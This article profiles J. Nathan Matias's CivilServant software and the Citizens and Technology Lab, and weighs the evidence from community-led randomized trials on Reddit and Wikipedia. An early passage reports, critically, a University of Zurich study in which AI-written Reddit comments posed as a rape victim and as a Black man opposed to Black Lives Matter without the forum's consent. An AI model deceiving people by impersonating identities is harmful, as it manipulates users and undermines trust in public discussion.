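# J. Nathan Matias and community-led experiments: from CivilServant to the Citizens and Technology Lab

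## What a community-led experiment is, and how CivilServant became CAT Lab

J. Nathan Matias is a social scientist and computer scientist at Cornell University who helps online communities run randomized trials of their own rules. He began this work as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he and Merry Mou, then a master's student in computer science, wrote a program called CivilServant. It lets volunteer moderators try a change on some conversations, leave the others alone and compare the results. The project built around the program took the same name, moved to Cornell in 2019 and is now called the Citizens and Technology Lab, or CAT Lab. It has worked with communities on Reddit, Wikipedia and elsewhere on problems such as harassment, unreliable news and the treatment of newcomers.

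Suppose the people who run a forum want to know if posting the rules at the top of a discussion makes people behave better. If they post the rules only where they expect trouble, the threads with rules will look worse than the threads without, even if the rules work. If they compare this month with last month, a big news story may explain the difference. Random assignment deals with both problems. When a program randomly decides whether each new thread gets the rules, the two groups will have roughly equal shares of heated and calm threads, and will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. A difference too large for chance to explain must then come from the rules. Matias (2016) based his causal claim about the project's first trial on the fact that any thread had an equal chance of receiving the rules. The result is an average for one community over one period, and a different community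 may well get a different result.

### What makes an experiment community-led

A field experiment is a randomized trial conducted outside the laboratory. A community-led experiment is a field experiment in which researchers work out the question and intervention with the community concerned, which must agree to the trial and can stop it. Matias and Mou (2018) used the term in the subtitle of their paper *CivilServant*, and presented the CivilServant software as a way for communities to evaluate their own policies and repeat each other's tests.

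Companies run field experiments all the time. In an A/B test, a firm shows two versions of an advertisement to different people to see which gets more clicks. Community-led experiments use much the same method, and *CivilServant* (2025), CAT Lab's own account of the software, uses the A/B test to explain what the program does. They differ from company experiments in who picks the goal and who knows about the test. When Matias gave a talk on the subject as a doctoral student, MIT's announcement mentioned hundreds of undisclosed pricing and advertising experiments a day on technology platforms.

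Academic researchers can also experiment on a community without its knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive an AI model was by having it write comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The accounts posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported. The researchers had not asked the forum's moderators, the volunteers who set and enforce its rules. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but stood by its approval of the study, so a university's approval is not enough to make an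 experiment community-led.

The Zurich researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They have a point, since people who know that a machine is arguing with them will probably react differently. But this is a reason not to tell each participant in advance, not a reason to bypass the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who approach it beforehand. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) called the Zurich study unethical and listed Matias and Mou's paper among examples of good practice. The list consists of resources from the coalition's own members, so it is more a recommendation among colleagues than an independent assessment.

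CivilServant described its work as "citizen behavioral science". Its invitation to moderators, *Join us at MIT To Create a Fairer, Safer, More Understanding Internet*, included a picture of more than 150 volunteers recording the wildlife at Cabrillo National Monument. Volunteers in a wildlife count supply observations, usually to answer somebody else's question. CivilServant almost reverses that division of labor. Its software collects the data, while the volunteers bring the problem, help design the test and decide whether it goes ahead.

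Some of CAT Lab's research doesn't fit the definition. The MacArthur Foundation's *Cornell University College of Agriculture and Life Sciences*, a record of grants to the lab, describes two approaches. The lab starts some studies by meeting with communities. When a problem is new and no community has yet brought it to the lab, the researchers instead identify a public concern, test how common the harm is, and then take their findings to communities.

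### Campbell's experimenting society

Matias took his guiding idea from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who imagined an "experimenting society" that tries out its reforms, measures the results honestly and drops those that fail. Matias and Mou cite Campbell's essay of that name, and in a talk at MIT Matias placed Campbell in a line with two earlier thinkers, the social psychologist Kurt Lewin and the philosopher Karl Popper. Lewin developed action research, in which the people who have a problem take part in studying it. Popper defended small reforms that an open society can correct when they go wrong.

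An obvious danger of an experimenting society is that whoever can test policies on millions of people already has a good deal of power over them, and gains more from the results. In his doctoral thesis, *Governing human and machine behavior in an experimenting society*, Matias (2017) argued that governing life online wisely requires people to remake large social experiments so that they follow democratic values. He was challenging a common view of experiments as scarce knowledge that strengthens experts. Part of his answer was that if many communities can test their own policies, evaluation stops being scarce and far more people can question the findings. The argument therefore depends on communities really controlling the trials, and on trials becoming cheap enough to be common.

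### Why Reddit's moderators were natural partners

Reddit, a site where people share links and vote on them, had already left much of its governing to volunteers. Its topic-based communities, called subreddits, have names that begin with "r/", and each has moderators who write policy, remove comments and ban people. In *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, Matias (2016) counted nearly 150,000 moderator positions across about 52,000 active subreddits, although many accounts held more than one. Moderators could therefore change a rule and see the effect within a week, without waiting for a company engineer.

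They had also shown that they could act against the company. On July 2, 2015, moderators of more than 2,200 subreddits disabled their communities, in effect going on strike. This cut into Reddit's advertising revenue, and management gave in within hours. Ellen Pao, the chief executive, stepped down the following week. Within two months, Reddit had also appointed its first chief technical officer, partly to give moderators better software. Matias had started fieldwork on the site in June. He interviewed 14 moderators from both sides of the dispute and collected statements from over 200 of the subreddits that took part.

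The fieldwork suggested that moderators might want evidence to support their decisions. Matias found that they answer to the company, their community and their fellow moderators all at once, and spend much of their time justifying what they do. One subreddit had begun publishing a report on its moderators' actions in response to complaints. The strike also showed a risk of relying on moderators. Some had closed their subreddits without consulting the members, who then censured them or even threw them out.

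### One trial from start to finish

The first trial took place in September 2016 on r/science, a forum for discussing new research that had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteers reviewing comments. It tested whether a sticky comment stating the forum's rules would help newcomers follow them. Moderators fix a sticky comment at the top of a discussion so that readers see it first.

Matias credits r/science with suggesting the experiment and its moderators with detailed advice on the procedure. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, proposed a second hypothesis, about whether posted rules change the number of newcomers who comment at all. Betsy Levy Paluck and Donald Green, specialists in field experiments, gave feedback on the statistical plan. So the community chose the problem and the remedy, and researchers had a large say in what the trial measured. Matias preregistered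 his main hypotheses and analysis, fixing them before he knew the results so that he could not pick the most flattering calculation afterwards. In *Reddit Mods*, a call for subreddits to repeat the early trials, CivilServant likewise asked for a few online planning conversations to agree on exactly how each experiment would work.

The plan then needed approval from a university ethics board and from the community. The ethics board looks at the risks to the people in the study. MIT's board reviewed the r/science trial, and Princeton's governed the later replications. The moderators of r/science also reviewed the study (Matias, 2016, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*). Their agreement is an example of community consent, which takes the place of permission from each person studied. Moderators usually give this consent on the community's behalf,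 or it follows an open discussion. Asking each newcomer beforehand would hardly have been possible, since nobody knows who will comment on a thread until they do. Under the terms of CivilServant's call, the moderators had to keep the research transparent to their subreddit throughout and could end it at any time.

Once moderators consent, they give permissions to a bot account, CivilServantBot. They choose what it can do, such as post messages and copy the moderation log, the record of moderators' actions. This is a stronger safeguard than a signed form because moderators can also revoke the access. The company that owns the platform makes no decisions at any step, but it has indirect influence. CivilServant reads and posts through the platform's application programming interface (API), the channel a site provides for outside programs, which the company controls.

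Once it has access, the software queries the platform at regular intervals and stores the results in a database. On r/science, it recorded the comments, which ones came from newcomers, and which ones moderators removed. It also randomly selected which posts would receive the rules.

The program used block randomization to do this. A separate coin toss for every post is fair but can give lopsided groups when there are few posts of some kind. The trial included 2,210 ordinary posts and 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, known as AMAs (for "ask me anything"). With 24 coin tosses, a split of 16 to 8 or worse happens about 15% of the time. In block randomization, the program first sorts posts by kind and groups them into small batches, or blocks. It fixes how many posts in each block will get the intervention and randomly chooses which ones. This keeps the groups balanced throughout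 the trial and lets researchers compare posts of the same kind with and without the intervention. Blocks also make errors easier to handle. When Matias discovered that software faults had affected two posts, he removed the two blocks of ten that contained them and kept the rest.

The bot posted the rules for 29 days. Partway through, Matias and the moderators made it wait two minutes before commenting, so that posts Reddit's automatic filter had already deleted would not enter the trial. The moderators also changed their forum's code so that they would not know which discussions had received the rules. This mattered because the trial counted a comment as rule-breaking if a moderator removed it, and a moderator who hoped the rules would work might otherwise have been more lenient in the threads that had them.

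Researchers do the analysis. Matias fitted the statistical models himself, and one of the moderators, William Budnick, commented on his approach. CivilServant also asked later partners to help interpret their results. A trial ends with a public debriefing, where the researchers report their findings to the community and its members can argue about them. The community then decides what to do. Matias and Mou studied two trials and their debriefings, and found that the evidence informed moderators' practice and community policies, and that communities and platforms repeated the experiments.

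### From doctoral project to Cornell lab

The project's own records indicate that CivilServant began in 2016, although Nesta, a British innovation foundation, dates the launch to 2014. Matias didn't start his fieldwork on Reddit until June 2015. The project's MIT Media Lab page, *CivilServant*, lists its first experiment as a test of posted rules in a community of 13.2 million subscribers, which is clearly the r/science trial of September 2016. When CivilServant invited moderators to its first summit in late 2017, it said it had been working with communities for a year and a half, which also puts the start in mid-2016.

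By the time of that invitation, Matias had finished his thesis and become a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton. CivilServant had hired its first staff with money from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the MIT Media Lab and a center for behavioral policy at Princeton. The summit took place at the Media Lab on January 27 and 28, 2018. According to CivilServant's *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet*, a hundred people came to the public talks and roughly 55 stayed for a workshop. About 25 of the workshop participants moderated 60 of the largest communities on the internet. The workshop produced 22 kinds of study, on subjects from moderators' mental health to the effects of moderation by AI. The organizers hoped to turn these into 50 to 100 experiments, but complained that paying for studies one at a time was wasteful.

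CivilServant was for a while a nonprofit supported by Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, journalists and activists. It was still one when Matias became an assistant professor at Cornell and the project began to move there from MIT. He merged it into the university in 2019, according to his *Research Publications*. The new name was introduced on November 25 of that year, at a summit in the Ford Foundation's building in New York. The Social Science Research Council's event notice, *Citizens and Technology Summit 2019* (2019), announced a "new identity" for the lab. The notice gave no reason for the change except that a doctoral project had grown into a center at Cornell, and neither Matias nor the lab seems to have published one since. The software is still called CivilServant.

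At Cornell, the lab found the broader funding it had wanted in 2018. The MacArthur Foundation gave it $300,000 over two years in 2020 and $900,000 over three years in 2022, both as flexible support. CAT Lab also names the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Ford, Knight and Mozilla foundations among its funders. None of the funders listed is a social media company, which supports the lab's description of its research as independent of the industry.

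Communities can lead experiments, but they still need a research team to carry them out. During the move to Cornell, CivilServant hoped that any community would eventually be able to create an account and set up its own experiment, but "for now" moderators had to write to Matias. CAT Lab now keeps the code in a free public repository, so a subreddit with a good programmer and a statistician could in principle run a trial alone. Few subreddits have either. According to the lab's 2025 account, someone has to enter each trial's settings in a text file, write custom Python functions where the trial needs them, and hand the stored data to researchers for analysis.

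CivilServant also supported fewer studies than planned. It had aimed to support dozens of new studies in 2018 alone, but the 2025 account lists eleven projects that have used the software since it began. A project can contain several trials, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but experiments have not become as plentiful and cheap as the thesis called for.

CAT Lab reported in October 2025 that the CivilServant software had supported nearly continuous research for almost a decade, while other research tools faced severe technical restrictions. It partly credited the communities that had helped design the software. CAT Lab's engineering page still listed CivilServant in August 2026, below newer articles on generative AI errors and ways of visualizing algorithms.

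## What the Reddit experiments found

Between August 2016 and February 2017, two of CivilServant's early trials tested messages at the top of Reddit discussions. On r/science, the message stated the forum's rules. On r/worldnews, a forum for news from outside the United States, it asked readers to check stories from unreliable outlets. Reddit has changed a good deal since then, so the results are partly a record of how the site worked at the time, as well as evidence about what moderators can do.

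### Posting the rules on r/science

When the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions on r/science in 2015, some commenters mocked his illness and his private life, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The moderators removed such abuse, as well as jokes, memes and medical advice. Matias recalled in 2019 that they had removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments in the month before the trial.

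Matias expected a notice to improve newcomers' behavior because psychologists had found that signs could influence littering and smoking in hotel rooms. He was less sure how it would affect the number of people who commented. A newcomer who saw a list of rules might decide that commenting was too much trouble, or that the forum was for somebody else. But the rules might reassure people who had stayed away for fear of abuse.

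From August 25 to September 23, 2016, the CivilServant bot posted a sticky comment in randomly chosen threads. The comment welcomed readers to r/science and warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic. It then linked to the full rules and ended with the sentence "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." Newcomers learned both what the rules were and that a large team enforced them, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

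Matias published the final analysis in 2019 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. It covered 62,457 comments, 18,264 of them by newcomers, in 2,190 discussions of journal articles. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, meaning that the moderators let it stand. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

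Accounts of the trial differ on whether the first figure is in percent or percentage points. Pacific Standard quoted a sentence from the paper about "an 8.4 percent increase," which would raise compliance from 52.5% to only 56.9%. But a Physics Forums post by TeethWhitener, *New paper about online harassment and participation in science threads*, shows that the paper's abstract uses "percentage points," and Matias used the same unit in his own summary. Compliance therefore rose from 52.5% to about 60.9%, a relative increase of 16%. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, a later review, uses the looser wording, giving the result as "8% more likely."

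Moderators could have more comments to remove even though compliance improved, because the notice also increased the number of newcomer comments. Suppose, as an illustration, that some threads without the notice attract 100 newcomer comments. At 52.5% compliance, moderators remove 47.5 of them. With the notice, the same threads attract 170 comments, and at 60.9% compliance moderators remove about 66. Removals rise by 40%, while the number of acceptable comments almost doubles, from 52.5 to about 104.

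The actual data had the same pattern. In his 2016 report to the forum, Matias found that the notice increased comment removals per ordinary thread by 36.1%, counting comments by everyone, not just newcomers. Total comments in those threads rose by 57.1%, while the chance that a comment on the forum would be accepted rose by only 2.2 percentage points. The removals include those by AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, so the 36.1% figure doesn't show how much of the extra work fell to people. A forum that wants more participants would probably accept more removals in exchange for more comments, though an overstretched team of volunteers might not.

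In question-and-answer sessions with scientists, or AMAs, the notice reduced newcomers' comments by 65.5% and removals by 28.6%. In ordinary threads, it increased newcomers' comments by 59%. This difference is partly why Matias's first estimate for the whole forum was lower than the published one. He first estimated that the notice increased newcomers' comments by 38.1% and compliance by 7.3 percentage points. The published paper covers 2,190 discussions and excludes the AMAs.

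Matias suggested several reasons for the difference. One is that the bot posted a different message in AMAs, which r/science had already been using. It was longer, contained many other instructions and left out the number of moderators. It also told students and academics how to get a label showing their expertise, which may have convinced other people that they didn't belong. Another is that most ordinary threads have very few comments, so newcomers have to guess what kind of reply they will get, whereas an AMA always has plenty. In an AMA, the message may also have put off people with off-topic questions or people who had come to collect upvotes in a busy thread, in which case the conversation may have been better without them.

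The trial can't separate these explanations because the message and the setting changed together. The comparison was also exploratory, since Matias had not planned it, and it included only 24 AMAs. When he analyzed the AMAs separately, he again found a fall of about 65%, but given the standard error, the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 86%. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a notice that draws people into one kind of discussion will do so in another.

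Even in ordinary threads, it is unclear why compliance improved, because the software recorded only people who commented. The notice may have changed what newcomers wrote, or it may have attracted people who would have followed the rules anyway. *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, by Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, offers some support for a change in behavior. They compared people's first comments in political subreddits with what they had written elsewhere on Reddit. Newcomers' adjustment before their first comment did more to keep a forum's norms stable than self-selection did. The study was observational and did not test a notice.

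The trial also counted all removed comments the same way, so deterring a joke improved the result as much as deterring an insult. The data therefore can't show how much harassment the notice prevented, although the title of the published paper begins "Preventing Online Harassment."

Matias estimated in the paper that displaying the rules could stop more than 2,000 first-time commenters a month from behaving badly and bring in over 40,000 more newcomers. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the trial, which recorded 18,264 newcomer comments in 29 days. Increasing even that total by 70% would add fewer than 13,000 comments.

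### Fact-checking and the ranking algorithm on r/worldnews

The r/worldnews trial tested whether a message to readers could also change what an algorithm did. The forum had more than 14 million subscribers, who submitted an average of 914 articles a day. Matias (2023) explained in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* that about 2.4% of these articles came from outlets that readers often reported as inaccurate, badly sourced or sensational. Moderators removed more than half of the articles from these outlets, but sometimes only after people had read and discussed them for hours. For the trial, they drew up a list of outlets that included the Daily Mail, the Sun and the New York Post.

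The moderators wanted readers to check these stories but feared that asking them to would backfire. Reddit's algorithm ranks articles partly by how readers respond to them. When an article moves up, more people see it and respond, which can move it up again. Through this human-algorithm feedback, a reader who posts a correction might help spread the story. In the 2023 interview *How Citizen Science is Helping to Improve Human-Algorithm Behavior*, Matias compared the problem to Panzagar, a campaign against hatred in Myanmar. According to its organizers, Facebook's algorithms treated the campaign's appeals for peace as a sign that hateful messages were popular, and showed those messages to more people. The r/worldnews moderators had not heard about Panzagar when they raised the same worry.

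Nobody outside Reddit knew exactly what its algorithm measured. The company had published 12 lines of incomplete, outdated code that ranked a post by its age and the difference between its upvotes and downvotes, without counting comments. But moderators believed from experience that comments mattered, either directly or because a long discussion makes a story look popular and so attracts votes. Over several months, Matias discussed the question with dozens of community leaders. They predicted that a prompt to fact-check would push unreliable articles up the rankings, and that also asking readers to vote might dampen the effect.

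The trial had three groups. In the control group, the software posted nothing. In the second, a sticky comment encouraged readers to research the story and post links to further evidence. In the third, the comment also encouraged them to downvote low-quality articles. Each block of 12 articles had four in each group. The trial began on November 27, 2016, but Reddit changed its ranking system shortly afterwards, so Matias analyzed only the 1,104 discussions from December 7 to February 15.

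| Outcome | No message | Fact-check | Fact-check and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a comment contains a link to evidence | Comparison group | Higher (p = 0.003) | Higher (p = 0.032) |
| Highest rank reached (preregistered) | Comparison group | No clear effect (p = 0.079) | No clear effect (p = 0.187) |
| Rank over time (exploratory) | Comparison group | Up to 25 positions lower | No discernible effect |
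| Vote score over time (exploratory) | Comparison group | Lower | Lower |
| Average comments per discussion | 61 | 12 | 22 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, both messages got people to post more links. Matias estimated that the fact-checking prompt could produce 27 more comments with at least one link a day, in a forum that received 494 comments a day on articles from these outlets. He did not assess the quality of the links.

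The effect on the algorithm was much less certain. Matias had preregistered a comparison of the highest rank each article reached in its first seven hours, and neither message had a clear effect on that rank. The paper gives slightly different p-values in its methods section, 0.088 and 0.193, but these are also above the usual threshold for significance. The planned test therefore gave no good evidence that fact-checking promoted the articles, as the moderators had feared, or demoted them.

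Matias thought the test had missed an effect because articles compete for places in the same ranking. When an article with a message falls, another rises, and it may be in the control group, so the arms of the trial can interfere with each other. He therefore ran an exploratory analysis of articles' ranks at four-minute intervals over seven hours, with a separate statistical model for each of the 105 time points. The models accounted for how many other articles with messages were in the top 300 and whether moderators had removed the article. Complete rankings of the top 300 existed for only 516 articles, all from January 13 onward.

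In this analysis, articles with the fact-checking prompt fell behind the control group during the first hour. The gap was widest soon afterwards, at an average of 25 positions out of 300, and then shrank. Reddit's first page of results tended to show fewer than ten articles, so a fall of 25 places from the top would hide a story from most readers. But the average includes articles that moderators had removed and articles that never made the top 300, all of which Matias scored as zero, so it does not describe a typical article on the front page.

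The drop is weaker evidence than a preregistered result would be. Matias chose the second analysis after the first found nothing clear, and another reasonable choice might have produced a smaller effect or none. He explained this in the body of the paper. But the abstract reports the 25-position drop without mentioning the planned test, and in the interview Matias likewise said that fact-checking had taken articles off the front page on average.

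Votes are the most likely link between the prompt and the ranking. Articles with either message had lower vote scores than articles without one, and those scores were central to ranking in Reddit's published code. In Matias's account, a few people posted other sources early in a discussion, later readers saw them, and the article then got fewer upvotes. He could not observe individual votes, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The results from the third arm, which used the voting prompt, fit it less well, since those articles also received lower scores but had no detectable drop in rank.

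Threads with the fact-checking prompt did not get the flood of comments the moderators had feared. They averaged 12 comments, against 61 in the control group. If the algorithm counted comments, the lower count may have helped push the articles down. It is just as possible that the articles had fewer comments because they had already fallen and fewer people saw them.

Reddit's change to its ranking system makes the result even harder to generalize. When Matias compared discussions from before and after the change, he found that the fact-checking prompt was at first associated with much higher vote scores, as he and the moderators had predicted, but the effect then reversed. He could not tell whether the new algorithm was responsible or whether readers had become used to the messages. One remedy he proposed was to keep randomizing the messages so that moderators would notice if the effect changed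 again.

Matias listed other limits in the published paper. The models may not have fully removed the interference between articles, and the effect's size and even its direction could depend on what else people were posting. Other sites use different algorithms. The trial also did not test what would happen if people trying to spread unreliable news learned of the result and changed tactics. It does suggest that a message to readers can affect an algorithm's rankings, but moderators elsewhere could not count on such a message to lower them.

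### What communities did with the evidence

Matias and Mou found in 2018 that evidence from CivilServant's trials informed moderators' practice and community policies. Both communities and platforms later repeated experiments. Platforms' involvement matters because a company can apply a finding far more widely than a single subreddit can.

These findings come from only two cases, and the researchers had built the software and helped run the trials themselves. Saying that evidence informed a policy also means only that moderators considered it. They might still decide against the intervention for good reasons, such as the extra removals on r/science. It is much harder to tell whether communities made better decisions than they would have without a trial.

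After its first summit in 2018, CivilServant wrote that one study could never provide enough evidence to solve a complex social problem. In spring 2019, it invited subreddits to repeat both experiments to learn which practices worked widely, since a subreddit with a different culture might respond differently. Communities could test posting the rules in sticky comments or possibly sending them in private messages. They could also test how fact-checking prompts affected discussions and rankings. CivilServant asked each community to send someone, if possible, to present the results at the next summit.

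Neither CivilServant nor CAT Lab seems to have published results from that call. The project list that CAT Lab published in 2025 includes "Preventing Harassment on Reddit," which could cover repeat trials, but the list gives no findings from them. So the 70% rise in newcomer comments and the drop of up to 25 positions still each rest on one trial in one community.

### Later trials of rules and reminders

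Other researchers have since tested related ideas, with mixed results. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 4,081 people on an imitation social media feed. Participants saw a message when they entered. The seven types of message included descriptions of how other people behave, statements of how people ought to behave, and appeals to empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Messages about how others behave increased engagement with relatively harmless content, a result similar to the rise in participation on r/science.

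The results may differ because the r/science message appeared in the discussion itself, where moderators would delete comments that broke the rules. People browsing an imitation feed had much less reason to take notice. The studies also measured different outcomes. Celadin and colleagues measured engagement with harmful content, while Matias measured whether newcomers' own comments stayed up. The null result is therefore a reason not to expect reminders to work everywhere, but it does not overturn the r/science finding.

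Reddit itself later tried showing people the rules while they were still writing. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a tool that checks draft posts against rules set up by a subreddit's moderators. For instance, if a draft on r/AskReddit has no question mark, the tool can display a message saying that posts must end in a question, or block the post. The trial lasted 63 days and included 97,616 users in 33 subreddits. The tool increased the number of posts that were still up after 72 hours.

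This trial is the closest of the later ones to the original idea, and it covered many more communities. But those communities had volunteered or accepted an invitation from Reddit employees, who sometimes helped moderators improve their rules. The tool also worked on posts, whereas the r/science notice was aimed at comments. The tool could respond to a particular mistake and even block the post, so its success is better evidence for timely, specific guidance than for a general notice at the top of a page.

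## What the Wikipedia experiments found

Volunteers write and police Wikipedia, so every language edition depends on new editors who stay. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked at 51,418 in March 2007. Editors had tried many remedies but found it hard to know which worked. In August 2019, at Wikimania, a conference for Wikipedia contributors, Matias presented plans for two trials. In his abstract, *Testing tools for Growth, Two case studies with five Wikipedia communities* (posted under his username, CS natematias, 2019), he wrote that Wikipedians had helped develop both designs, and he described a process that required community consent.

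### Why the lab studied thanks

Since 2013, Wikipedia has had a "thanks" button that lets one editor thank another for a particular edit. *Thanks for Stopping By* (Goel, Anderson and Zia, 2019) explains that anyone can see who thanked whom, but not for which edit. In the four editions that later joined CivilServant's trial, only 4% to 7% of editors had ever sent a thanks. An older feature called WikiLove lets editors send each other a message with a picture, such as one of a kitten.

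Editors disagreed about whether thanks mattered. According to Global Voices' *Kittens, Baklava, and Bubble Tea*, a post by the CivilServant team, many told personal stories about the good that thanks had done, while others doubted that people cared. The team also raised the concern that symbolic rewards could become an easy way to get more work out of volunteers. The share of these messages that went to newcomers varied by edition. It was more than 10% in three of the 27 editions the team examined and less than 3% in five others.

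It is less clear that editors chose the subject. Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the lab and a group of community leaders decided together to study gratitude. But Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Software for Participatory Randomized Trials with Wikimedia Communities* records a $233,000 grant, starting in April 2018, for trials of gratitude with four Wikipedia communities. When CivilServant wrote its post after that summer, it was only beginning to find partners. Matias had also studied the two features in 2014 and had been hearing from curious editors ever since. Editors were therefore interested in the subject, but the researchers and their funder had largely settled on it before the partner communities joined. Those communities probably had more influence on the design.

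### The thanks trial

Members of the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish editions worked with the lab on the trial. *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia*, Bayer's review for the volunteer newspaper The Signpost, describes how it worked. An automated classifier picked out edits that looked well-meant and harmless. Editors who had made such an edit in the previous 90 days were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that volunteers could thank or to a control group. The software showed the first group's edits to 334 experienced volunteers, who decided whether to send thanks.

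The researchers followed 15,558 editors, both newcomers and experienced contributors, for six weeks. Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn't just for Turkey Day* (2020) quoted the first results. The share of editors still active after two weeks rose by an average of 2 percentage points. In the Arabic edition it rose from 11% to 13%, a relative increase of about 18%. Editors in the thanked group also sent 43% more thanks to others, although from a low base, since most editors never use the button. The researchers detected no average effect on the time people spent editing.

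Retention can rise without a measurable change in time spent editing if the people who return do very little. The researchers also had to estimate that time from the gaps between edits, which is imprecise. They thought a larger trial might find an effect, but very probably one of under three minutes a week.

Volunteers could decline to thank someone, which makes the retention figure harder to interpret. In 2026, the Citizens and Technology Lab reported that volunteers had thanked more than 2,700 people, or about a third of those assigned to the thanked group. A fair comparison has to include everyone randomly assigned to either group, thanked or not, because volunteers presumably chose the better edits, and people who make better edits may stay longer anyway. The lab attributed the effects to "organizing volunteers to thank others," which suggests that it made this comparison. If so, the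 2-point effect is an average that includes many people who received no thanks, and the effect on those who did could be almost three times as large.

CAT Lab's account of the results has since changed:

| Outcome | First report, 2020 | Preliminary results, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying active | Two-week retention up 2 percentage points | Active for longer, no figure given |
| Thanks sent to others | Up 43% | Up 61% |
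| Time spent editing | No effect detected over six weeks | More time, no figure given |

The lab did not explain the differences, but one possible reason is a longer follow-up, since the newer account refers to "the following months." The study was still under review more than five years after the first report. Both accounts support the first two effects. The claim that thanks led people to spend more time editing is weaker, because the earlier analysis looked for that effect and did not find it.

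### Why an observational study found more

Goel and colleagues had concluded from observational data that thanks had a strong positive effect on editors' short-term activity. They matched editors who had received a thanks on a given day with editors who had not, but who had similar experience, recent activity and numbers of earlier thanks. In a sample from the Polish edition, the thanked editors averaged 9.6 edits the next day, compared with 5.7 for the unthanked editors. The thanked editor made more edits in 46 pairs, and the unthanked editor made more in 15.

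Matching can balance only what researchers measure. Suppose an editor spends a weekend rewriting articles about castles. Someone thanks her on Saturday, and she continues on Sunday. Another editor with the same record receives no thanks and stops on Saturday because he has finished his project. Comparing the two would make it seem that the thanks caused her Sunday edits, even though she would have made them anyway. In the CAT Lab trial, random assignment spread people like her across both groups. Goel and colleagues accepted that some unmeasured factor could explain their result, but thought this unlikely because the characteristics they used predicted later activity with an accuracy of just over 90%. That accuracy does not rule out this problem, because a model can predict activity well in general and still fail to predict when two similar editors will behave differently on a particular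 day.

Still, the two studies may both be right. Goel and colleagues counted edits on the following day, while the CAT Lab trial estimated time spent editing over six weeks, a period in which a burst of four extra edits would barely register. The trial also deliberately included newcomers, whereas thanks normally go mostly to editors who are already active. The trial is better evidence for a community deciding whether to organize a thanking campaign.

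### What sending thanks did for the senders

A companion trial tested whether thanking people also encouraged the volunteers who did it, which would give a campaign a second benefit. The researchers used banners on the site to recruit experienced editors from the German, Polish and Persian editions. They asked a randomly chosen group to review other people's edits and thank four contributors, and asked the rest to carry out routine tasks. Everyone answered a survey before and after.

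The researchers had predicted a benefit but found no clear one. For socially supportive activity, measured through thanks sent and edits to articles and their discussion pages, the p-value was 0.74, far from significant. For positive feelings about one's own contributions, it was 0.065, just short of significant. A modest effect on feelings therefore remains possible, and the results do not prove that sending thanks makes no difference.

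The survey also showed that people who did more mentoring or more monitoring for vandalism felt more emotionally drained, although those who did more monitoring also felt more positive about their work. These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned editors to these tasks. In the comments under Bayer's review, an editor signing as Just N. objected that the findings did not match their own view of mentoring and patrolling, and suggested that the researchers might not have gone deep enough. Bayer answered that a mismatch with one editor's experience did not show that the researchers were wrong. He was right, but it is still reasonable to ask what a short survey can measure, since words like "draining" may mean different things to someone who removes spam and someone who settles quarrels.

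### Welcome messages on French Wikipedia

The French trial tested a much more common practice, the ready-made welcome message that many editions send to new accounts. French Wikipedians wanted to know if theirs kept people editing. The researchers preregistered the analysis and randomly assigned 57,084 new accounts to receive a welcome message, a version that also invited them to contact a mentor, or neither. Bayer's *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* reported no significant effect on whether people made an edit within a week or on the time they contributed. The offer of a mentor made no significant difference either.

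This null result is informative because the trial was large. In a small trial, "no significant effect" may only mean that the researchers had too little data. If a tenth of new accounts normally come back and the researchers divided the accounts equally among the three groups, the margin of error on the effect of a welcome would be about half a percentage point. An effect as large as the 2 points in the thanks trial would therefore have been hard to miss. Welcomes may still have a very small benefit, or one that retention figures don't measure, such as helping a newcomer find the help page sooner.

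The result conflicts with an earlier trial on English Wikipedia, in which an invitation to the Teahouse, a forum for newcomers' questions, seemed to improve retention. The French study's researchers suggested that the invitation may have worked differently from a welcome message, or that the Teahouse result was a false positive. The Teahouse study made several comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. With 20 independent tests of things that have no effect, for example, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 64%.

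Later evidence makes the French result less surprising. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, tested a special homepage for newcomers across 27 editions. In *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, Bayer reported that the homepage raised the odds of making a first edit within a day by 1% but did not change retention. An earlier, smaller experiment in four editions had more encouraging results. A community that relied on those results could have spent years on a feature that did little to retain newcomers.

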